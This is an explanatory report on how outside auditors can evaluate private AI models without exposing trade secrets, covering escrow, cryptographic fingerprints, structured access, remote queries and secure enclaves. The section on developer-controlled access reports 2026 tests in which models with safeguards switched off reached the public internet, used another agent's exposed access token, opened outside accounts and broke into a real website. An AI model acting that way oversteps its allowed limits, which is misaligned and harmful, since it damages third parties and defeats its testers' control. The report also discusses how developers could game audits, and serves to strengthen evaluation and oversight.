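Suppose the chemist's process is worth 100 to the manufacturer if no competitor has it, and 40 to each of them if one competitor does. Once she has explained everything, the manufacturer no longer needs to pay her for the information. But she could still sell it to a competitor for up to 40, which would cost the manufacturer 60. The manufacturer should therefore be willing to pay her between 40 and 60 to keep quiet. It would pay only if no competitor gets the process, so she would gain nothing by also selling it to one.

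A developer's threat to tell others how its model works is ineffective against an auditor. An auditor earns nothing from being the only outsider who knows, so it would lose little if the developer told others, and the developer would hurt itself. The auditor, however, could take the secret to a competitor after the audit. Paying the auditor to keep quiet would make the audit worthless, because outsiders could not tell whether the payment was to protect a trade secret or to hide a bad result.

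*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), which calls the earlier threat "blackmail", studies a seller who reveals only part of an idea. In its model, two firms try to develop the same product, and a firm earns Π if it alone succeeds and nothing otherwise. A firm with all of the seller's knowledge succeeds with probability θ. The seller first tells both firms enough for each to succeed with probability *r*, then sells the rest to one of them.

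The firm that buys the rest of the secret can expect to earn θ(1 − *r*)Π, because it earns Π only if it succeeds and the other firm fails. The other firm can expect *r*(1 − θ)Π. Either firm would therefore pay at most the difference, (θ − *r*)Π, to be the buyer. If Π is 100, θ is 0.8 and *r* is 0.3, the seller can get up to 50. If she reveals enough to raise *r* to 0.5, she can get only up to 30.

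Anyone can claim to be holding something back, so the seller also risks some of her own money, which she loses if the buyer earns nothing from the product. That risk is smaller for a seller who really has more to reveal. A seller with less money to risk has to reveal more to be convincing.

A developer could similarly show an auditor part of its work and deposit money that it would lose if the model turned out to be dangerous. But the part a developer hides may contain the faults, whereas a seller hides more of the same valuable knowledge. The developer would also lose its deposit only if somebody found a fault. Buccafusco and colleagues make the same objection to a tax on harmful trade secrets, since nobody could tell which secrets to tax without examining them. Taxing all trade secrets would not help much either, because hiding evidence of wrongdoing is at least as valuable as hiding a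 good idea.

### Showing a secret in stages

Burstein argues that sellers can often reveal facts about a secret before revealing the secret itself, so they don't have to choose between revealing it and keeping it. His main example is a biotechnology company that has found a promising compound and needs a large drug company to test and sell it. The compound's chemical structure is the most valuable secret and the easiest to copy, so the company reveals it last.

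| Stage | Agreement | What the biotechnology company shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | None | The disease, the market, how the compound acts, some early results |
| Serious interest | NDA limited to evaluation | Closely held data on how well it works |
| Outline of a deal | Term sheet | Raw data on benefits and toxicity; perhaps the structure, to a few people or an independent team |
| Negotiating the final contract | Contract under negotiation | The structure |

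The compound usually has a patent, but at this early stage competitors may be able to design around it. The confidentiality agreements almost never lead to lawsuits. Burstein thinks they work mainly as a signal that the companies now owe each other more care. Only a few drug companies are large enough to be partners. One that stole a compound could be cut off from future deals, and it would be several years behind in testing the drug.

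Some buyers and sellers of technology keep working together long after the sale. When the biotechnology company Millennium agreed to share its genetic technology with Monsanto in 1997, the contract set up joint committees that met regularly and a procedure for settling disputes. These let the two companies deal with questions about access as they arose, which could also help in an audit that lasts months.

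The evidence for all this is limited. The account of the drug deals comes from one Boston-area company's chief executive, general counsel and documents. Burstein offers his examples as proof that such arrangements exist, but leaves open how common they are.

Staged disclosure suits audits in one respect, because auditors mostly want facts about a model rather than the model itself. An auditor could start with ordinary questions and answers, and ask for raw reasoning or internal access only if the results are unclear. But the biotechnology company withholds its toxicity data until the third stage, after the buyer has become interested, and the purpose of an audit is to find the equivalent of that data. If the developer controls the order and can stop at any stage, the auditor may never see it. The two sides should therefore agree at the start which results will trigger deeper access.

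A head start also protects a model's weights much less than it protects a new drug. Someone who steals a compound still has years of trials ahead, while a thief can run stolen weights as soon as they have enough computers.

Reputation should work better, because there are few leading developers and an auditor that leaked one company's secrets would probably struggle to get access to the others. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce employment contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, so developers there have more reason to care which auditors they can trust.

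But developers can also avoid auditors who are known for harsh reports. In the drug trade, the companies at risk of theft decide who gets the next deal. A lenient audit puts customers and the public at risk, and they usually have no say in which auditor a developer hires.

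## Can a model be evaluated through escrow?

In escrow, the owner of a secret deposits it with a neutral third party, who releases or uses it only on conditions that both sides have agreed to. This keeps the secret away from the other side, whereas patents and confidentiality agreements rely on the law to stop people from misusing a secret they have already seen.

Arrow's chemist could deposit her recipe with an agent, who would hand it over once the manufacturer had paid. This would protect her from theft, but the manufacturer still wouldn't know what the recipe was worth unless the agent tested it and reported how well it worked. Similarly, storing a model's weights with an agent protects them but doesn't show whether the model is safe.

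### How software escrow works

A company that licenses specialised software often gets a working program without its source code, the text that programmers need to fix or change it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer may have a program that nobody can maintain. But the source code is usually one of the supplier's most valuable secrets, so the supplier does not want to hand it over in advance.

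They can solve this with a three-party contract. The supplier is the depositor, the customer is the beneficiary, and a company that specialises in storing such material is the agent. In 2018 Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) considered a deal for gambling software that included a standard contract from the storage company Iron Mountain. It works like this:

1. The supplier sends the agent its source code and a description of the files. The agent checks that the delivery matches the description.
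2. The supplier sends new versions as its contract with the customer requires. The customer has to check that they arrive.
3. The customer can ask for the code if a release condition occurs. The conditions are that the supplier goes bankrupt, enters receivership, stops operating normally, or breaks its contract so badly that the customer has to take over the work.
4. The supplier has 20 business days to object that no such condition exists. If it objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.
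5. If the supplier does not object, the agent releases the code. The customer must keep it confidential and may use it only to get what the original contract promised.

Iron Mountain takes no responsibility for whether the code is complete or works, unless someone pays for further checks. Without them, a customer might discover only after a bankruptcy that the supplier had deposited a broken version. VITA's *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, therefore advises customers to have the deposit verified. The Louisiana contract offers five levels of checking:

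| Check | What the agent does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Confirms that the files are readable, lists them and scans for viruses | $2,750 |
| Level 1 | Also looks for instructions and lists the tools needed to rebuild the program | $5,250, or by quote |
| Level 2 | Rebuilds the program from the source code | By quote |
| Level 3 | Compares the rebuilt program, bit by bit, with the one the customer uses | By quote |
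| Level 4 | Installs the program and runs tests that the parties have supplied | By quote |

Level 4 is the closest to an audit, though it tests whether a program works rather than whether it is dangerous. Level 3 shows whether the customer's program came from the deposited code. An agent could not easily do the same for a large AI model, because rebuilding the model would mean paying to train it again, and a second training run would probably produce slightly different weights. The agent would have to compare the weights directly instead.

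### Depositing a microbe for a patent

Patent law has a similar arrangement for living things. WIPO's *Introduction to the Budapest Treaty* explains that a written description is not enough for a microbe found in soil and improved through mutation, because someone following the description could not be sure of getting the same strain. The applicant therefore deposits the microbe in a culture collection, which can supply samples to others.

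Before the Budapest Treaty came into force in 1980, applicants often deposited the same microbe in several countries to be safe, and some collections gave them almost complete control over who could have a sample. Under the treaty, one deposit in a recognised collection counts in every member country that uses such deposits, and the law determines who is entitled to a sample.

The collection gives the depositor a dated receipt and keeps the microbe for at least 30 years. The depositor promises not to withdraw it during that time. According to the treaty's regulations, published by WIPO, the collection can discuss the deposit only with people entitled to a sample, and it must tell the depositor whenever someone else receives one. The collection tests whether the microbe is alive but, like an ordinary software escrow agent, does not test whether the deposit does what its owner claims.

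European law lets patent applicants limit who receives samples of a deposited biological material. *Deposit, access and re-deposit of a biological material*, a chapter of a European Union directive, allows anyone to request a sample once the patent application has been published, provided they promise not to pass it on and to use it only for experiments. But the applicant can insist that samples go only to an independent expert until the patent is granted. If the application fails, the European Patent Office's *Implementing Regulations to Part II of the Convention* keep that restriction in place for 20 years from the filing date.

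The person who wants to know about the microbe nominates the expert, who tests it and gives an opinion. The expert must keep the sample away from third parties, including the person who asked for the opinion. That person gets an answer without getting the microbe, which is very close to what a relying party wants from an audit of an AI model.

Until 2017, the expert needed either a place on an approved list or the applicant's consent. The European Patent Office (2017) dropped this requirement to make samples easier to obtain. Experts now declare that they are independent, and the office makes inquiries only if it has serious doubts. Experts must still have suitable experience and equipment.

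AI developers would probably want a veto over the expert, and they have more to lose than patent applicants. A patent applicant expects exclusive rights, after which anyone can request a sample, whereas a developer usually plans to keep its weights secret for as long as they are valuable.

### Storing a model for later

Some companies already offer escrow for AI. One of them, Codekeeper, lists weights, training data and settings among the things a supplier can deposit (*What is AI escrow?*). The escrow agent releases them if the supplier fails, stops supporting the system, or changes its terms in a way that disrupts the customer's business. This arrangement keeps the customer's system running but does not involve assessing the model.

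A stored model could still help with an investigation. Suppose a model passes its audit, and six months later someone uses it to plan an attack. The developer may have replaced the audited version by then. If the escrow agent had kept a copy of that version, investigators could find out whether the auditor had missed something or the developer had weakened the safeguards since. The contract would need to list a serious incident as a release condition, and it could let an expert test the copy without giving it to anyone else.

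Evaluation through escrow would work only if the developer deposited every version it sold. Frequent deposits are normal in some industries. Under a 2011 agreement with ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, the operator of a domain registry had to deposit its whole database every week and any changes every day.

The main drawback is the risk of theft. An agent that held the weights of several leading models would be an attractive target, and it might not be able to cover the losses from a leak. The Louisiana contract limits Iron Mountain's liability for most losses to one year's fees, about $2,000 for the basic service after the first year. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars.

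Developers also have legal reasons for caution. From January 2027, an Illinois law will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A developer could encrypt the deposit and leave the key with a second agent, so that a thief would have to steal from both, but someone would still have to decrypt the weights to test them.

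### Letting a neutral party run the test

Bucknall and colleagues suggest using a neutral intermediary who can see everything in an evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. This could solve the problem of the 200 virology questions. The developer gives the intermediary a version of the model without safeguards, and the auditor supplies the questions and scoring rules. The intermediary then runs the test and reports the score. It can also assure the developer that the auditor kept to the agreed test, and assure the auditor that the developer did not see the questions.

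Evaluating a model through escrow requires no new technology. However, Bucknall and colleagues expect it to be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. Both sides would also have to trust the intermediary to be unbiased and to keep their secrets.

A single score may not be enough, either. To interpret a low score, the auditor may need to read the answers, try new questions and perhaps train the model further. The intermediary could do this if it had the right experts, but then it would be a second auditor. It could also pass answers and new questions back and forth, but this would be slower and reveal more about the model to the auditor. An intermediary therefore seems best suited to fixed tests that need little interpretation.

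Running the model is expensive too. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that even some models with downloadable weights need specialised hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Holding those weights would take ten AI chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model at a useful speed would take more.

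An intermediary without such hardware could rent it from a cloud company, but that company would also need to be trustworthy. If the intermediary used the developer's computers instead, the developer might be able to see the questions. Governments could share the cost of a neutral facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that the parties to an international agreement would jointly verify and that could run computations without revealing private information.

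### Proving which model was tested

Escrow can also help with a narrower problem. A developer might submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one. The identification numbers that Bucknall and colleagues propose would help honest developers keep track of versions, but a dishonest developer could give two models the same number.

A cryptographic hash is harder to fake. It is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and the same file always gives the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash, produces 64 characters. The fingerprint for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the one for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The calculation is designed so that nobody can feasibly recover the file from its fingerprint or find a second file with the same fingerprint.

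With invented fingerprints, an audit could use it like this:

1. On 1 March, the developer calculates the fingerprint of model A's weights, which begins 7c1e. It signs a dated statement of the fingerprint and gives it to the auditor.
2. During the audit, an independent person calculates the fingerprint of the weights under test. It also begins 7c1e, so this is model A.
3. In June, an inspector does the same on the computers that serve customers. If the fingerprint is the same, customers are getting the weights that the auditor tested. If the developer has switched to model B, the inspector gets a different fingerprint, perhaps one beginning 09d4.

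Cryptographers call the first step a commitment. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer cannot later claim that the auditor tested a different model. Only the fingerprint leaves the company, so this avoids the theft risk and hardware cost of depositing the weights.

Auditors can make commitments too. An auditor could publish a fingerprint of its questions before the test, then show the questions to a judge if the developer accused it of changing them afterwards. A fingerprint alone doesn't hide a secret that has few possible values. If the auditor commits to a pass mark between 0 and 200, the developer can calculate all 201 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The auditor can prevent this by appending a long random string to the pass mark before calculating the fingerprint.

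The weak point is that someone has to check the files the computers are really using, because a customer cannot calculate the fingerprint from the model's answers. A developer with thousands of servers could keep model A on only the few it expects an inspector to visit, so the inspector should choose servers at random and without warning. Secure hardware might eventually do such checks automatically, although *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration of one such system used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Brundage and colleagues mention new methods that may detect large changes to the weights from a model's answers alone, but their limits are not yet well understood.

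Fingerprints can also fail to match when nobody has cheated:

- Developers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the size of the file and gives it a new fingerprint.
- Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the fingerprint, even if the model behaves identically.
- Any update to the weights changes it too, including one that fixes a safety problem.

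A fingerprint does not show how much a model has changed, because altering one weight in a trillion causes a mismatch just as replacing the whole model does. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, and perhaps to repeat some of the tests. Compression can affect a model's behaviour, so the auditor should ideally test the compressed version that customers will use. For updates, the developer could keep a dated list of fingerprints with the reason for each change.

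A match can also be misleading, because the developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. It could remove a filter or rewrite the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The developer should therefore commit to the filters and instructions too, with a separate fingerprint for each file so that an inspector can see which part has changed.

### Has any developer done this?

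A brief search found no frontier developer that had deposited its weights with a neutral agent, and no proposal from 2025 or 2026 for developers to do so. The search did not cover the text of bills before the US Congress. According to a newsletter by Nolan (2026), the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August 2026 to discuss a framework for evaluating models, but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework includes terms on weights.

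*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes what may be the closest example. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, put a model supplied by Anthropic and biology questions from the UK's AI Security Institute on a protected part of a computer, where neither side could see the other's material. The test took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the questions were public, so neither side risked a real secret.

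## How much can auditors learn through access the developer controls?

A developer that does not want to deposit its model with anyone can keep it on its own computers and let auditors use it through a controlled interface. This is called structured access, and most outside evaluations of private models work this way. Auditors can learn a lot about a model through structured access, but they have to trust the developer about what is behind the interface.

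### From handing over models to lending them

In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, proposed structured access as a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer would keep the weights and decide who could use the model and for what. People could use and study it but not copy it or remove its safeguards.

Handing over a model's weights is risky, even to a select group. In February 2023, Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this as an example of accidental exposure. If the researchers had used the model through an interface instead, Meta could have closed their accounts.

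However, an interface built for customers may not suit researchers. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what researchers need. According to Hurel and colleagues, they distinguished several kinds of access, including sampling a model's outputs, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They also found "little clarity" about which functions would be most useful to researchers.

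### What developers give evaluators in practice

Evaluators have since become more specific. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, lists what it needs for a good evaluation:

- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version the developer plans to release
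- the ability to turn safeguards on and off
- an interface for fine-tuning the model
- regular discussions with the developer's own testers, including the results of their internal tests
- enough time to finish testing and report back before the model's release.

The institute's quickest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. Its most thorough testing, which involves outside experts and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several weeks. Because time is often short, the institute designs its experiments and drafts the form of its report before it gets access to the model.

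It was also considering doing most of its tests on an earlier "proxy" model, which developers could provide sooner. But it is hard to know whether the proxy is similar enough to the model customers will get. If the developer keeps training the model after the audit, it may gain abilities the auditor never saw.

Limits on how quickly auditors can send requests can also slow an evaluation. If an interface accepts 50 requests a minute, asking 200 questions 100 times each takes almost seven hours, and the auditor has to start again for every version of the model. Auditors therefore want higher limits than ordinary customers get. They also want protection from automatic suspension, since testing for dangerous abilities means sending many requests that look like misuse.

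Governments have gained fairly deep access. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, which it used to look for weaknesses.

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models still unreleased. Developers "frequently" gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

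Private evaluators' access terms are harder to find and seem to vary more. METR has received raw reasoning text from four leading developers, but Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Relaxing a model's safeguards also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) describes two sets of tests that summer in which its models reached the public internet and did things the testers had not intended. The UK institute had switched off the filters that block hacking requests and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had told the models which simulated networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do online. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token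 that another company's AI agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside internet services.

Irregular, a security company, ran the other tests. The models in them were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment wrongly. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into the real site.

OpenAI responded by reviewing how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and how testers should monitor models and report incidents. The review is reasonable, but it could also delay the most useful kinds of access.

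Access also depends on politics. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release, but had now dropped the request. The request may explain why the institute was reportedly going to miss out on new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

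CAISI, now renamed, had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The public learns little from tests whose results stay inside the government, however good CAISI's access is.

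### Running a program on data the auditor cannot see

Asking a model questions is of limited use for finding out what is in its training data or how millions of people use it. The developer could hand over the data, but it may contain personal information and trade secrets. A remote query lets an auditor analyse the data without seeing it.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many documents in a training set explain how to grow a certain virus:

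1. The developer puts the real documents on a server it controls. It gives the auditor mock data, which here consists of ten invented documents in the same format.
2. The auditor writes a program to count documents about the virus and tries it on the mock data. If three of the ten are about the virus, the program should return 3.
3. The auditor sends the program to the developer and explains what it is for.
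4. The developer reads the program and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. It would reject a program that copied out the documents, for example.
5. The approved program runs on the real documents.
6. The developer sends back the result, say 412. The auditor never sees the documents themselves.

OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the GPT-2 trial, makes free software for this called PySyft. An auditor can write any analysis in the programming language Python, which is more flexible than using an interface the developer designed. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, notes that a company that builds its own interface for audits can decide which kinds of audit it supports and refuse any others as too expensive. PySyft lets the auditor propose those other audits, though the company can still refuse them.

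Even a count can reveal what one person did. If one query counts everyone who watched a video, and a second repeats the count with Alice excluded, the difference shows whether she watched it. A technique called differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random error to each result. The error hides any one person's effect on the total but hardly matters when the total is in the thousands.

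#### Social media recommendations

The first big test of remote queries came in 2023, when the Christchurch Call worked with OpenMined to let outside researchers study the algorithms that recommend content on LinkedIn and on Dailymotion, a French video site. The Christchurch Call is a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations that formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, to tackle extremist content online.

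Dailymotion uploaded data on its videos, including their titles, their tags and how strongly its algorithm recommended them. The researchers asked whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They sent Dailymotion their code with an explanation of the method, and Dailymotion approved it. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

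LinkedIn let researchers remotely query about 70 million rows of data, according to OpenDP, which supplied the differential privacy software. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos got 75% of the recommendations. The researchers never saw the underlying data, so they avoided the legal liability that usually comes with handling it.

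These projects showed that outsiders can answer real questions about a company's private data in this way. They did not show how the recommendations affected people, which would take other data. The researchers also had to rely on the companies to upload complete and accurate records. A finding that an algorithm does not favour suggestive videos could be wrong if the record of what it recommended was incomplete or inaccurate.

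#### Training data

In 2024 OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried the same method on training data for a language model. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how an evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents for three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. Most of the documents were ordinary web text, but the UK institute had supplied some that contained a lot of information about the three agents.

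The evaluator used a simple keyword search, which ranks documents by how often they use a word that is rare in the collection as a whole. The results were mixed:

| Search term | Share of relevant documents found | Share of results that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |

The search could show that the training data contained information about each agent, which was its main purpose, but it was much worse at showing how much. Nine in ten results for RSV were irrelevant, and the search missed two in five of the relevant documents. A better search method would probably help, and OpenMined suggests one that accounts for context.

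In this trial, the partners knew which documents were relevant, so they could calculate what the search had missed. In a real audit nobody would know this, so an auditor who found nothing might not know whether the data contained no relevant documents or the search had missed them. OpenMined concludes that evaluators should measure how well their method works, for example on a public dataset where they have planted relevant documents, before they run it remotely.

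EleutherAI inspected the results before releasing them, and the evaluator received only a summary. OpenMined also acknowledges that its software could not yet verify that the query had run as agreed, on the data the owner had promised. The lack of verification matters little between friendly nonprofits, but a developer with something to hide could leave the worst documents out of the dataset it uploaded.

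Governments are also interested in remote queries. CAISI has signed a research agreement to use PySyft in its evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

### The RUSI framework for lending access securely

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made the most detailed attempt to work out which kinds of access are risky. For its report, Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff from AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. The report covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government testers.

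Its central tool is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access would help someone misuse it. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Part of the matrix looks like this, with a dash where the report gives no rating:

| What the evaluator gets | Stealing the model | Learning how to build a similar one | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards |
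|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Medium | Low | – | High |
| A view of weights and internal activity | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| The ability to change weights or safeguards | Medium | – | High | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model is the riskiest kind of access overall, and that no kind is free of risk. The risk ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The risks also depend on the set-up. For instance, if an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, tampering with that copy should not affect customers.

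The report recommends protections for each risk. To prevent theft, for example, developers could keep weights in an environment that blocks all exports, screen evaluators' staff, and require evaluators to destroy data after the audit. Accounts should expire automatically, because an intruder can use a forgotten one. Evaluators should ask only for the access they need.

It also makes three broader recommendations:

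- Developers, evaluators and governments should use the same names for levels of access. The report suggests the three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues.
- They should agree on common standards for granting, securing, monitoring and ending access, and for responding when something goes wrong.
- They should share information about incidents and use it to update the matrix, since there is little evidence so far about which threats occur in practice.

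Most of this seems sensible, and an evaluator that already meets a common security standard might spend less time negotiating with each developer. But the report is mainly about protecting developers from evaluators. It makes developers responsible for all the technical protections and recommends logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and checking their queries for suspicious patterns.

This conflicts with what auditors want. The UK institute asked developers to guarantee that they would not log its tests, because the logs would contain its questions. The incidents in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for monitoring, though not necessarily by the developer. The institute found the problem through its own security monitoring, which picked up unusual data transfers, and told OpenAI six days later.

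As a compromise, the auditor could keep the full logs while the developer records only the time, size and number of requests. The developer would then be able to detect a large attempt to copy the model, but not see the auditor's questions. If the developer suspected misuse, a neutral person could read the full logs.

### What the developer could still hide

The main weakness of structured access is that the developer controls every part of it. The developer runs the interface, so it can see the tests. It also decides which requests to approve, and it could connect the auditor to a different model from the one it sells.

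Defenders of structured access can reply that contracts and logs reduce these risks. A contract could forbid the developer from reading or keeping the questions, and require it to test the same model it sells. In a dispute, logs could show what happened. A developer that broke such a contract would risk a lawsuit and a scandal, and would have to rely on any employees who knew to stay silent.

A detailed contract is more useful when the auditor would notice a breach. The auditor knows at once if the developer provides access two weeks late, refuses to supply a helpful-only model or cuts off an account. The contract could list the kinds of analysis the developer must allow, set a deadline for approving each query, and let the auditor publish how many queries the developer refused. Unless the contract has such terms, the developer can refuse queries without breaching it. In OpenMined's deployments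 up to early 2025, the owner could approve or deny every question.

Copying the questions is much harder to notice. Remote queries also expose the auditor's methods, because the developer has to read the code before approving it. OpenMined was working on a way to keep code private, but a developer would then need some other assurance that the code was safe to run.

An auditor can sometimes detect copying later. Suppose it writes 200 equally difficult virology questions, uses 100 of them, chosen at random, in this year's audit and keeps the rest on paper. Next year, the developer's new model answers 40 of the unused questions correctly but only 10 of the used ones. A gap that large would almost never happen by chance, so the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model to fail the old questions. But by then the first audit is over, and the auditor has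 used up the questions it held back.

Auditors can most easily catch a developer switching models when the model is already on sale. They can open an ordinary account under another name, ask the same questions there and compare the answers. If the audited model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the public one refuses 70%, that suggests a switch. This doesn't work before release, or for a version without safeguards, because customers have no access to those models.

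The developer's own logs are weak evidence of which model the auditor tested. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* notes that a dishonest owner could delete a model's records or swap an audited model for an unaudited one, and leaves protection against this to future versions of the software. The auditor can keep its own record of every question and answer to check whether the developer later misquotes the results, but that record would not show which model produced them.

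Contracts and logs are therefore good at keeping an honest developer organised and exposing open obstruction, but they offer limited protection against a developer willing to cheat in secret. This weakness matters more when the auditor finds nothing dangerous. If an auditor finds that a model can guide a novice through making a virus more dangerous, the finding is credible even though the developer ran the interface, because a developer has little reason to make its model look more dangerous than it is. If the auditor finds nothing, the developer may have shown the auditor the wrong model or prepared for the test, so a reassuring result needs stronger proof of what the auditor tested.

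## Can a secure enclave test a model while neither side sees the other's secrets?

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware keeps encrypted, so that even the people running the machine should be unable to read its contents. A developer can put its model into an enclave, and an auditor can add its questions. A program that both have approved then runs the test, and neither side sees what the other put in. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. This gives the auditor much better evidence of what it tested than the developer's own interface can.

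In 2026, outside evaluators tested a private Google model this way. The test worked, but the model was small, and the evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways.

### The steps of an enclave evaluation

Suppose an auditor wants to put its 200 secret virology questions to a model whose weights are also secret. The steps below mostly follow *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design by computer scientists at Cambridge:

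1. The two sides agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, score the answers and report the total.
2. A computer with a suitable chip starts the program in an enclave. The chip creates a new key for the session and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The enclave creates a second pair of keys for receiving secrets. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that never leaves the enclave.
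4. The chip signs an attestation. This contains the public key and the fingerprints (cryptographic hashes) of the software in the enclave.
5. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. If any of them differ, it sends nothing.
6. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with its questions.
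7. The program runs the test. The enclave releases the result, say 15 out of 200, with a second attestation that links it to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program. Then it shuts down, and the memory key disappears.

The signature in step 4 depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from a real chip. Because the signed statement includes the enclave's public key, an impostor cannot substitute its own key and collect the secrets.

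The fingerprints are useful only if both sides know which software they belong to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Google's pilot, explains that the software should therefore have a "reproducible build", so that anyone who builds it from the public source code gets exactly the same file and the same fingerprint. An auditor without the skills to do this can rely on others, because it takes only one honest person to rebuild the software and publish the mismatch to expose a developer who has substituted different software.

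The second attestation shows which weights the auditor tested, but the developer might still serve customers different ones. Schnabl and colleagues propose that developers run their public services in enclaves too. Each enclave would compare its model's fingerprint with the one in the audit record before answering anyone, and stop if they differed. Every answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit result, which a customer could show to a regulator if the answer was harmful. Nobody would need to inspect servers at random, but the developer would have to move its whole service into enclaves.

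### Checking code that neither side wants to show

An enclave runs whatever program the two sides agreed on, even one that leaks. If the program contains a line that sends the auditor's questions to the developer, the chip will still produce a valid attestation for that program, and the developer will receive the questions. So both sides need to read the code before they send their secrets.

But the code may be secret too. The software that runs a model can reveal how the developer designed it, and an auditor's code can reveal its scoring rules. *Double Blind Evals* suggests letting the developer black out parts of its code while the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. This is possible because even the most secret model consists of basic operations that everyone knows, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, and the secret is how the developer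 has combined them. Nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the auditor would know that the hidden code cannot leak the auditor's questions.

This works only if the developer can write its code using only the listed operations, which Google could not do in its pilot.

### A slow prototype and a quick rehearsal

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version of their design on Amazon's cloud in 2025. Amazon's enclaves had little memory and ran on ordinary processors, without the graphics processors that normally run language models, so the researchers used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, a summarising task, and a collection of real conversations between people and AI systems, which they used to measure how often the model gave toxic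 answers.

| Set-up | Tokens a second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
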